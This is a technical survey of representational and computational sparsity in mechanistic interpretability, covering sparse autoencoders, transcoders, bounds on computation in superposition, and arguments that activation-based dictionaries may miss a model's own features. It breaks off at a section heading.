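# Sparse activations and sparse computation in interpreting neural networks

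## What representational and computational sparsity mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of a trained neural network through the variables it computes internally and the steps that lead from one variable to the next. Much of this work relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few things out of very many matter at once. The field's best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), describes a language model's internal state at a given word with some tens of active variables out of tens of thousands, and people can name many of them. Representational sparsity means that few variables are active on any one input.

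Computational sparsity means that each variable depends on few other variables and affects few others. A description can have sparse variables but dense connections between them, in which case a reader knows what the network represents at each step but cannot follow how it got there. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, compared this to computer code. A programmer can reason about a function with 5 arguments, but a function with 32,000 is nearly impossible to reason about, even if every argument has a clear name. Farnik and colleagues concluded that interpretability needs sparse connections as well as readable variables.

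### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token, which its layers update one after another. The network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, while its weights, or parameters, are numbers learned in training that stay the same for every input.

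Researchers call the running vector for a token the residual stream, because each part of the network adds its output to that vector and leaves the rest in place. Every layer has two such parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, through several units called heads. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. With the token positions left out, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as

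$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The residual stream is therefore the sum of everything earlier parts wrote, and a late layer can read directly what an early layer added.

The MLP layer in a typical older model has the form

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the vector into a longer list of numbers, one for each neuron. The function $\phi$ then acts on each number separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W_2$ turns the result back into a vector of the original size. Because of $\phi$, the effect of an input on an output depends on which neurons are active, which makes the MLP layer hard to describe with fixed connections.

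A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, so that the activation vector $h$ is a sum of directions $w_i$, each scaled by the value $f_i$ of its feature:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i.$$

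A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Superposition is the case in which a network represents more features than that, so that some directions overlap. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, shows what the overlap costs. For directions of length one, reading off feature $i$ gives

$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j.$$

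The second term is interference from the other features. It stays small if most of the other $f_j$ are zero, so superposition works best for rare features. In the extreme case, two features share one dimension, one represented by positive numbers and the other by negative numbers. Shi and colleagues report that, as the two features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

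Superposition is one reason individual neurons often respond to several unrelated properties. Perpendicular feature directions that do not line up with the neurons have the same effect. For certain families of simple logical tasks on sparse inputs, a network of fixed depth that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers, even with superposition. So a result about how many features a layer can store does not carry over to how many it can compute.

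Researchers use SAEs to recover features when neurons are poor units of description. An SAE is a wide network with one hidden layer, and people train it on the activations of the model they want to study. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$s = \phi(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} s + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector with perhaps 1,000 entries, and $s$ may have 32,000. Each entry of $s$ is a latent. A latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it becomes active, and a decoder direction, which is what it contributes to the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$. Together the latents form a dictionary. A common training loss is

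$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |s_i|.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises total activation, which drives most latents to zero. This second penalty is a proxy for L0, the number of non-zero entries, which gradient-based training cannot minimise directly. Some SAEs, including those of Farnik and colleagues, omit the penalty and instead set all but the $k$ largest latents on each token to zero, which fixes L0 at $k$.

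Each latent is meant to represent one feature, but the loss does not guarantee this. Zhao notes that an objective that only rewards reconstruction cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Zhao therefore treats an SAE's features as proposals that experiments on the model must confirm.

### Nodes, edges and the cap on local edges

Researchers describe a computation as a graph. The nodes are units of the computation, such as latents or neurons, and the edges show which nodes depend on which others. A circuit is a subset of nodes and edges that is supposed to carry out some behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a node's activation with zero, an average or some other value and checking whether the behaviour changes.

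The simplest case is one MLP layer with an SAE on its input and another on its output. The input latents pass through the first decoder, then the MLP, then the second encoder, and come out as output latents. This chain is a function from latents to latents, and one can ask how each output latent $s_{y,i}$ responds to each input latent $s_{x,j}$. The partial derivatives

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}$$

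form the Jacobian matrix of the function on that input. A large entry means that a small change in input latent $j$ noticeably moves output latent $i$.

If both SAEs keep $k$ latents active on each input, the Jacobian has at most $k \times k$ non-zero entries, because the rows and columns of inactive latents are zero. With $k = 32$ and two dictionaries of 32,000 latents, at most 1,024 of roughly a billion entries can be non-zero. Representational sparsity therefore limits the number of edges between latents on any one input.

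The cap still allows many edges, since all 1,024 entries can be substantial, and nothing in the training of a standard pair of SAEs discourages this. A latent's direction usually spreads over many neurons, so one input latent affects much of the MLP, and every output latent depends on the whole result. The cap also applies to each token separately, so it does little to limit the number of edges across a large body of text. An output latent may depend on 32 input latents at one token and a different 32 at the next, and the full list can grow to thousands. The latent then resembles the function with 32,000 arguments, even though only 32 of them are non-zero at a time.

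The number of edges grows quickly across a whole model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for language models built by Anthropic. About a hundred latents were active per token, yet even short prompts could produce millions of edges. Their largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active latents per token on average, so a ten-token prompt would have about 2,350 nodes and on the order of a million pairs in which one node is upstream of the other.

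### Three ways of counting edges

The word "edge" refers to several things in this literature, so a claim that a computation is sparse means little unless the reader knows which kind of edge was counted.

Local edges are dependences that hold on one input. Farnik and colleagues count them using the Jacobian. Entries between active latents are almost never exactly zero, so they count those whose absolute value exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.01. One weakness they discuss is that all the entries can shrink below the threshold while the pattern of dependence stays the same. For example, an identity matrix multiplied by 0.005 has no entries above 0.01, but each output latent still depends on exactly one input latent. They therefore also compare several norms of the Jacobian. Uniform shrinking lowers all norms at about the same rate, while real sparsification lowers the norms that add up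 many small entries and leaves those that depend on the few largest entries roughly unchanged.

The other weakness is that a derivative describes only small changes. An output latent may not respond to a slight change in an input latent and still switch off when the input latent falls far enough. The Jacobian can therefore be sparse even when the graph of dependences is not, although a sparse graph always has a sparse Jacobian. How much this matters in practice depends on how close to linear the map between latents is, which has to be measured.

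Global edges are dependences that stay the same for all inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate why they are useful with a latent that responds to Polish surnames. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that this latent, before the MLP layer, activates another latent after it. The experimenter still does not know whether English surnames would also activate the second latent, or whether the Polish-surname latent sometimes fires without any effect. Averaging over many sentences does not solve this, because it loses the information about any particular one.

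With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the attribution from one latent to another is the activation of the first times a derivative, and both factors vary with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues get around this with a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active network that they train to imitate the MLP layer and then put in its place. The direct contribution of latent $i$ in one layer to latent $i'$ in a later layer then splits into two factors:

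$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{varies with the input}} \times \underbrace{\left(d_i \cdot e_{i'}\right)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of the earlier latent, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $e_{i'}$ the encoder direction of the later one. With a fixed factor of 0.5 and an activation of 4, the earlier latent adds 2 to the input of the later one. On a sentence where the earlier latent is off, it adds nothing, but the global edge of 0.5 is still there. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, used a combination of SAEs and transcoders for the same purpose and obtained a graph that is strictly linear through the MLP layers, with no need to approximate the effect of a node.

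Ameisen and colleagues call the fixed factor a virtual weight. Each of their latents can write to the outputs of several later layers, so they sum the decoder directions that a latent writes before the receiving layer and take the dot product of that sum with the receiving latent's encoder direction. Virtual weights cover only the direct path through the residual stream. An effect that passes through an attention head also depends on where the head attends, which varies by prompt.

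Global edges also have a serious drawback. Because millions of latents share one residual stream, nearly every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. For a latent that promotes the names of games, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest virtual weights led to latents with no clear relation to games. The connections became much easier to interpret after the researchers adjusted the weights for how often and how strongly the two latents fire together in real text. A raw count of global edges would therefore make almost any model look dense, and a count that includes this adjustment depends partly on the text used.

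One can also count the model's own parameters instead of using a dictionary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines a node as a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a part of the network reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero entry in one of the model's weight matrices. The smallest MLP circuit, one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, has 3 nodes and 2 edges. Weights can be exactly zero, so the count needs no threshold, and researchers can study the model directly rather than through a substitute network. In an ordinary model, though, almost every weight is non-zero, so the measure is informative only for models whose training forced most weights to zero.

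The choice among these counts depends on what researchers want a dictionary for. A research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability series, distinguishes modelling a representation from modelling a computation. If a dictionary only describes activations, readable latents that reconstruct them are enough, because the dictionary is just another set of coordinates for the same vector. Readable latents and low error are not enough when the dictionary has to describe computation, since a substitute can produce the right output by a different mechanism.

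### Two dictionaries for the same map

Representational and computational sparsity can differ even in two dimensions. Zhao points out that if a model uses two coordinates densely, rotating them may preserve reconstruction quality but make the individual coordinates meaningless. The following example shows this numerically.

In this example, an MLP layer's output equals its input. The input dictionary has one latent for each axis, and for one input the latents are (3, 2). Two possible dictionaries for the output both have decoder directions of length one. Dictionary A uses the same two axes as the input dictionary, while dictionary B uses axes turned by 45 degrees, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Dictionary B's first latent is $(3+2)/\sqrt{2} \approx 3.54$ and its second is $(3-2)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The example allows only inputs whose first latent is at least as large as the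 second, because otherwise dictionary B's second latent would be negative and a ReLU encoder would set it to zero.

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Output latents | (3, 2) | (3.54, 0.71) |
| Active latents (L0) | 2 | 2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of activations | 5 | 4.24 |
| Jacobian, row by row | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) |
| Sum of absolute Jacobian entries | 2 | 2.83 |

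Reconstruction and L0 are the same for A and B. The usual SAE penalty, the sum of activations, is lower for B. The sum of absolute Jacobian entries is lower for A, where each output latent depends on one input latent, than for B, where each depends on both.

Which dictionary the activation penalty favours also depends on the input. For latents $(a, b)$ the sum is $a + b$ under A and $\sqrt{2}\,a$ under B, so B has the lower sum only when $b$ is more than about 0.41 times $a$. At (3, 1) A has the lower sum, 4 against 4.24. At (2, 2) B needs one latent where A needs two, so L0 favours B as well. The dictionary that SAE training finds would therefore depend on how often the two latents are similar in size in the data. Because the map is linear, the Jacobian sums stay at 2 and 2.83 on every allowed input where both input latents are active and the first is strictly larger.

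*A is for Absorption* (2024) shows a related effect in trained SAEs. The paper describes an SAE with four latents, trained on artificial activations made from four known features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one feature could fire only if another did, the sparsity penalty led the SAE to use one latent where two features were present, with no loss in reconstruction. This made the representation sparser, but the latents no longer matched the features that generated the data.

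Dictionary A's sparser incoming map doesn't by itself make A the right dictionary, because its outgoing map can be denser. Suppose the next layer has one latent that depends only on B's first direction. Under B, it depends on one latent, with weight 1. Under A, it depends on two latents, with weight 0.71 each. Dictionary A then has 2 edges coming in and 2 going out, while B has 4 coming in and 1 going out.

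With a single such reader, A still has fewer edges, 4 against 5. With two readers the totals are equal, and with three or more B has fewer. The sums of absolute weights also cross at two readers. A penalty on only the first MLP layer's Jacobian would favor A in all of these cases, because it covers only the incoming edges.

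## Sparse features with dense connections (2020 to 2024)

Interpretability researchers wanted sparse connections before they had sparse autoencoders. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features connected by weights form circuits, and that people can read algorithms directly from those weights. The circuits it described often had fewer than a dozen features. Their connections were weights of the original network, so a reader who knew what two neurons detected could see how the first affected the second.

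Their main example was InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one form a small grid, and the positive weights lie along a curve. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. Weights from detectors for the opposite orientation are negative. To test this reading, the team set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. Even here the connections were only approximately sparse, because there were also many smaller weights whose role the team did not understand.

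*Visualizing Weights* (2021), from the same series of articles, compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program and treats them as the ultimate thing to understand. Neurons with several meanings make this difficult. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suggested either "unfolding" the network into features with one meaning each or training networks that have no neurons with several meanings.

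Most work up to 2024 pursued unfolding, usually with SAEs. An SAE unfolds the activations at one place in the network but leaves the weights between places unchanged. Researchers judged SAEs by L0, by reconstruction error, by how much the model's predictions worsened when the SAE's output replaced the real activations, and by whether people could name the latents. These metrics evaluate one dictionary at a time, so a dictionary could score well on all of them and still have thousands of connections per latent. It made sense to look for meaningful latents first, because a connection between two meaningless ones isn't useful. But this left open whether the latents were the model's own units of computation. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) distinguish the directions an SAE returns from the components on which later computation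 causally depends, and leave open whether the two match.

### Why researchers expected a sparse mapping

The hope of finding sparse connections rests on the idea that a dense network imitates a much larger sparse one. On this view, an MLP layer has far more true units than neurons, few of these units are active at once, and each connects to few others. Mack and colleagues adopt this as their working picture of the MLP. In support, they note that models using only a small fraction of their MLP parameters on each token scale well, but this is indirect evidence at best.

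Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that such an imitation is possible. Their task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of $m$ yes-or-no input features, of which at most $s$ are active. One neuron can compute the AND of a pair, because $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The obvious solution therefore uses one neuron per pair, or about $m^2/2$ in total.

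Their construction uses each neuron for many pairs of inputs. Each of $d$ neurons receives a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so it is active when at least two inputs in its subset are active. Each input joins each subset with probability $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$. To read off the AND of two features, one averages the activations of all the neurons that receive both, about $p^2 d = \log^4 m$ of them.

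Suppose 20 neurons read both feature 1 and feature 2, and one of the 20 also reads feature 7. If only features 1 and 2 are active, all 20 neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If only features 1 and 7 are active, one neuron outputs 1 and the others output 0, so the average is 0.05 instead of the correct 0. The error stays small because few features are active together and few neurons read any given three features.

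To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the construction needs on the order of $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ neurons, which is far below $m^2/2$ only when $m$ is very large. Shi and colleagues point out that $\log_2^8 m$ is already about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$ for a million features. With an allowed error of 0.1, the formula without its unknown constant gives $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ neurons, more than the $5 \times 10^{11}$ needed for one neuron per pair. The result shows how the number of neurons grows with $m$ but gives little information about networks of realistic size.

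The construction shows how a network can have a sparse underlying graph even when its neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron with 100 inputs takes part in 4,950 ANDs, and its activity has no simple meaning. But in the circuit that the network emulates, each AND depends on exactly two features. If trained networks worked this way, a dictionary with the right latents would reveal a sparse mapping between them.

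Hänni and colleagues extended the result to inputs that are themselves in superposition, for which the required width grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ (the paper's abstract gives the weaker $m^{2/3}$). Small readout errors can grow from layer to layer, so the construction alternates the AND layers with layers that correct these errors. A network of width $d$ can then emulate a sparse circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, using twice the circuit's depth, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

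None of this shows that training finds such solutions. Hänni and colleagues suggest it might, because a wide enough MLP with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable, given a suitable readout. They also point out that if random weights make a feature readable, finding that feature in a trained model is weak evidence that the model uses it. In January 2025, researchers raised a related concern by training SAEs on networks with random weights.

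Evidence from small trained networks is mixed. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy version of the all-pairs task where neurons were scarce but parameters were plentiful. Shi and colleagues review a toy experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. With a loss that raised errors to the fourth power, it learned a sparse code in which each feature used five to seven neurons. The outcome seems to depend on the loss and on which resource is scarce.

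### How much a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a lower bound on the number of bits in the weights of an architecture that can compute any ordered list of $m'$ ANDs, where the weights determine which list. The same ANDs can be listed in $m'!$ orders, and each order needs its own setting of the weights, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, which is on the order of $m' \log m'$. For 1,000 ANDs, this is about 8,500 bits.

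A network with a fixed number of $n \times n$ weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of $n^2$ bits. Computing $m'$ features therefore requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons, and $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. A longer argument gives the same bound for networks that may make errors on some inputs. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the limit, with on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. Storing the features requires only about $\log m'$ neurons, exponentially fewer than computing them.

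The all-pairs construction produces about $m^2/2$ outputs with roughly $\sqrt{m}$ neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that this doesn't break the bound, because the construction computes one fixed set of functions, whereas the bound applies to an architecture that must handle any list it is given. The two results for deep networks also differ, with capacities of about $d^{1.5}$ and nearly $d^2$. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher figure to the thresholding that Adler and Shavit apply after each stage. Shi and colleagues doubt that exact readout alone explains the gap, because the tasks also differ.

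Two posts on the Alignment Forum replaced logic gates with whole small networks. *Circuits in Superposition* concluded that the number of small networks that fit into a large one depends on their parameter count and not on their neuron count. Its treatment of errors over several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected construction. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with $D$ neurons per layer can hold about

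$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

small networks of width $d$, if at most $z$ of them are in use at once. With $D = 1{,}000$, $d = 10$ and $z = 1$, that is 10,000 small networks, where giving each its own neurons would allow 100. With $z = 10$ the formula gives 100 again, so the advantage disappears. Superposition of computation therefore depends on very sparse use, more so than storage does.

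In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found sharp thresholds for how wide a stored vector must be for separate threshold units to read the AND of every pair of features from it. When the number of active features $k$ is very small relative to the total number $m$, the required width approaches a multiple of $k \log m$. The multiple is 16 if the expected number of wrong outputs must vanish, and 8 if all outputs must be right with high probability. Tuning the units' bias lowers these to 4 and 2. For a million features with ten active, their more detailed formulas give widths between about 1,400 and 2,600. The stored vector is small, but computing the AND of every pair takes about half a trillion readout units, one for each pair, along with their weights.

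These bounds are an argument for sparse connections only if a network computes close to as many features as it can. A network near Adler and Shavit's limit has only about $\log n$ parameters for each feature it computes, and a feature with thousands of unrelated incoming connection strengths would take thousands of numbers to specify, so the network couldn't have many such features. A network that computes far fewer features could have dense connections without violating any bound, and nobody had measured how close trained models come to the limit.

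### Circuits made of SAE latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues returned to drawing circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), using SAE latents as the nodes. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each SAE missed between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in the activations, so they also made the SAE's error at each location a node, which lets the graph account for everything the model computes.

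Their test cases were questions of grammar. The model reads "The teacher" in one run and "The teachers" in another, and a metric $m$ measures how strongly it prefers "are" to "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when its activation in the first run takes the value it has in the second. Running the model once per node would be too slow, so they used a linear estimate called attribution patching:

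$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the metric is to the node, and the bracket is how much the node's activation changes between the runs. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every node at once. The estimates were too low for nodes in the first layers, so the main experiments averaged the gradient over ten points between the two activation values, a method called integrated gradients. Nodes whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold were kept.

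They estimated the effect of each edge with a similar linear approximation, averaged it over the examples, and kept only the edges whose average effect passed a second threshold. These are averages of local edges, so they may not hold on other text.

To measure how much a circuit $C$ explains, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and computed

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

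where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node averaged out. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on the grammar tasks, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. The comparison is not quite fair, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry much more than one neuron. When they removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance collapsed.

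They annotated one 86-node circuit by hand, for sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with a distant subject. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause between subject and verb, and others promote the matching verb form. This account is readable and plausible, but the circuit scored only 0.21, so most of the effect lay in nodes that the threshold had excluded.

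Latent-level circuits also proved useful for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to identify professions from text in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then looked through the classifier's circuit and removed the latents that seemed to concern gender. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent, and accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance. Removing the latents did not require any data in which gender and profession varied independently.

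The results are weaker evidence about sparse computation. The circuits are small partly because of the thresholds. Even if only a few nodes are important for one grammatical task, each could still depend on thousands of others across all text.

### Training a dictionary on the model's output

A standard SAE learns whatever features help reconstruct the activations, whether or not the model uses them. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead trained the SAE to keep the model's final predictions unchanged. They put the SAE's output back into the frozen model and ran the remaining layers. The loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution over next tokens is from the original, plus the usual penalty on the latents' activations.

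Braun and colleagues saw a risk that the altered activations could lead to the right predictions through different computations in the later layers, so they trained a second version that also penalises differences from the original activations at every later layer. The table compares three SAEs on the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT2-small, chosen because they worsen the model's predictions by similar amounts.

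| SAE training | Latents active per token (L0) | Latents ever active | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needs about two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE for the same effect on predictions, so much of what the standard SAE represents seems to matter little to the model's output. Making the standard SAE larger or training it for longer did not close the gap. The end-to-end SAE took two to three and a half times as long to train.

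The plain end-to-end SAE did change how the model reached its predictions. The model's activations were much further from the original ones at every later layer, even though its predictions were nearly the same. The version with the extra penalty kept later activations about as close to the original ones as the standard SAE did, with few additional active latents. That makes it the better candidate for studying what the model does, although similar activations at each layer don't prove that the mechanism is the same.

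End-to-end training improves the choice of latents, but no term in its loss pushes each latent to depend on only a few latents in another layer. A dictionary trained this way may still have fewer edges on each token, simply because fewer of its latents are active.

### Transcoders

The transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues took on the MLP layer itself. An SAE rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder receives the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output:

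$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1.$$

This design allows the split into an activation and a fixed weight. Once transcoders replace the MLPs, the only nonlinearity left on the direct path is the ReLU of each latent. A later latent $i'$ takes the dot product of its encoder direction $e_{i'}$ with the residual stream, a sum that includes the term $z_i d_i$ written by the earlier latent $i$. The earlier latent therefore contributes $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_{i'})$ to the later one's input before the ReLU.

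For paths through attention heads, Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention scores as given without explaining them.

The fixed weights made it possible to infer some of what a latent does from its connections, as in the original circuits programme. For a latent in the first layer, the dot product of its encoder direction with each token's embedding shows which tokens activate it. For one latent, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly Polish surname endings. Dunefsky and colleagues also tried to work out what randomly chosen latents in GPT2-small did without reading the text that activated them. In one case, the connections led back to latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that the latent fired on semicolons inside academic citations, and the activating text confirmed this.

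Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs on GPT2-small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. At a range of penalty strengths, they measured L0 and the rise in the model's prediction loss when a transcoder replaced the MLP layer or an SAE's reconstruction replaced the layer's output. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs on all three models, and the advantage seemed to grow with model size. The researchers chose the learning rate by a search on transcoders only, which may have favoured transcoders. In a blind rating of 50 latents of each type from Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents, a difference too small to mean much.

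They also revisited a known circuit that GPT2-small uses to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They recovered most of the behaviour by keeping only a handful of latents in the transcoder for one important MLP layer. Latents did better than the same number of neurons when fewer than 24 were kept, but the 24th latent raised the scores of all years equally and hurt performance sharply. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model.

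A transcoder's sparsity penalty applies to its hidden layer $z(x)$, so few latents are active on each token. The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ have no penalty, and each latent can read from and write to every dimension of the residual stream. Two transcoders with 32,000 latents each have about a billion weights $d_i \cdot e_{i'}$ between their latents, and the loss does not push any of them toward zero. These weights are fixed and easy to compute, but dense. Dunefsky and colleagues got sparse, readable circuits by pruning. They worked backwards from one latent and kept only the largest contributors at each step. Later cross-layer transcoders let a latent write to several layers, partly to shorten the paths through these circuits.

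### Feature splitting and absorption

By 2024 there were also signs that the activation penalty influences which latents a dictionary contains. One is feature splitting, in which a latent gives way to several narrower ones, each covering part of the same inputs, as researchers make the dictionary larger and sparser. Braun and colleagues note that, in the limit, a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own latent, with excellent reconstruction and an L0 of 1. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 higher in their standard SAE than in their end-to-end SAE. This suggests that some of the standard SAE's fine distinctions between latents helped reconstruction more than prediction.

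The sparsity penalty also causes absorption, an effect described in *A is for Absorption*, in which an SAE uses one latent where two features are present. Suppose a general feature, such as "begins with S", is always present when a specific one, such as "the word snake", is present. Let their directions be perpendicular and of length one, and let both have value 1. A dictionary with one latent per feature uses two active latents with a total activation of 2. A dictionary whose specific latent points along the sum of the two directions needs only that latent, with an activation of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the input perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. Its "begins with S" latent does not activate on "snake", although anyone who reads the label would expect it to.

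Absorption also adds connections. Suppose a later latent depends only on whether a word begins with S. With one latent per feature, it needs one incoming edge. If the latents for 20 specific words have absorbed the general feature, it also needs an edge from each of them, for a total of 21. Splitting has the same effect, because a later latent that uses the general feature must read from every piece. Only one of these edges is active on any single word, so the local edge count stays low. The number of global edges grows, but none of the standard measures of dictionary quality counted them.

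## The case that activations do not reveal the model's own features (January 2025)

Absorption and splitting come from a particular training penalty, so a better penalty might remove them. In January 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that there is a more fundamental problem with methods that decompose each layer's activations in isolation, including SAEs, principal component analysis and the reading of single neurons. They claimed that these methods will probably find features of the activations, which can differ from the features of the model.

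Features of the activations describe the statistical structure of the vectors at one layer. One could define them as the decomposition that encodes those vectors in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the variables the model uses in its computation. To define these, Chughtai and Bushnaq suggested drawing a graph with a node for every feature and an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another. The model's features are then the ones that make the whole graph simplest, with few edges and clearly separate modules. This definition requires computational sparsity, but training a dictionary only to reconstruct activations uses no information about that sparsity.

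### Four examples

Activations can carry patterns from the data that the model never uses. Suppose a network computes a function of two inputs, $x$ and $y$, and every data point happens to lie on a complicated curve. Even if the network doesn't use this relationship between $x$ and $y$, the curve is still present in the activations, and an SAE would use latents to represent it. No finite model can exploit every regularity in its training data, and many of the unused ones remain in the activations because the activations are functions of that data. Chughtai and Bushnaq concluded that explaining the activations in full could be harder than explaining the model.

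Even where the model does use a structure, the learned dictionary may divide it differently than the model does. For example, an SAE with 500 latents can cover a curve in a ten-dimensional space with 500 short segments, and SAEs do something similar with the position signal at the input of GPT2-small. Later layers might instead read 100 directions that divide most of the curve coarsely and the few stretches that matter for their computation very finely. The activations alone don't show which stretches those are.

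In the third example, which concerns composition, a layer represents four objects (a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle), and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with one latent per object has an L0 of 1, while a dictionary of colours and shapes has an L0 of 2, so the sparsity penalty favours one latent per object. A later latent that depends only on "blue" then needs two incoming edges instead of one, and with ten shapes it would need ten.

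The penalty does not always favour combinations. If $k$ colours and $k$ shapes are present at once, combinations need $k^2$ active latents and separate features need $2k$. With three of each, combinations need nine and separate features need six, so a well-tuned SAE should find the separate features. Chughtai and Bushnaq gave this counterexample themselves, and they argue that the model may use either representation and that L0 does not show which one it uses.

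Computing a function also leaves by-products in the activations. Suppose ten ReLU neurons together approximate $x^2$. The output weights read a single direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron activations, and the nine directions perpendicular to it have no effect. An SAE trained on those ten activations need not return the one direction that matters. In a network this small, a researcher could find it from the output weights. That is harder if 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 such functions, with ten neurons for each function, so that every neuron serves 20 functions on average. The ten-dimensional spaces then overlap, and an SAE would break them into directions that mostly differ from the ones later layers read. The SAE's latents could still look meaningful, because each would tend to fire when the input of its function is present, but their connections to the next layer would be numerous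 and hard to follow.

In that situation, a dense graph between latents would provide little information about the model, because the density would come from a poor choice of nodes.

### Animals and their attributes

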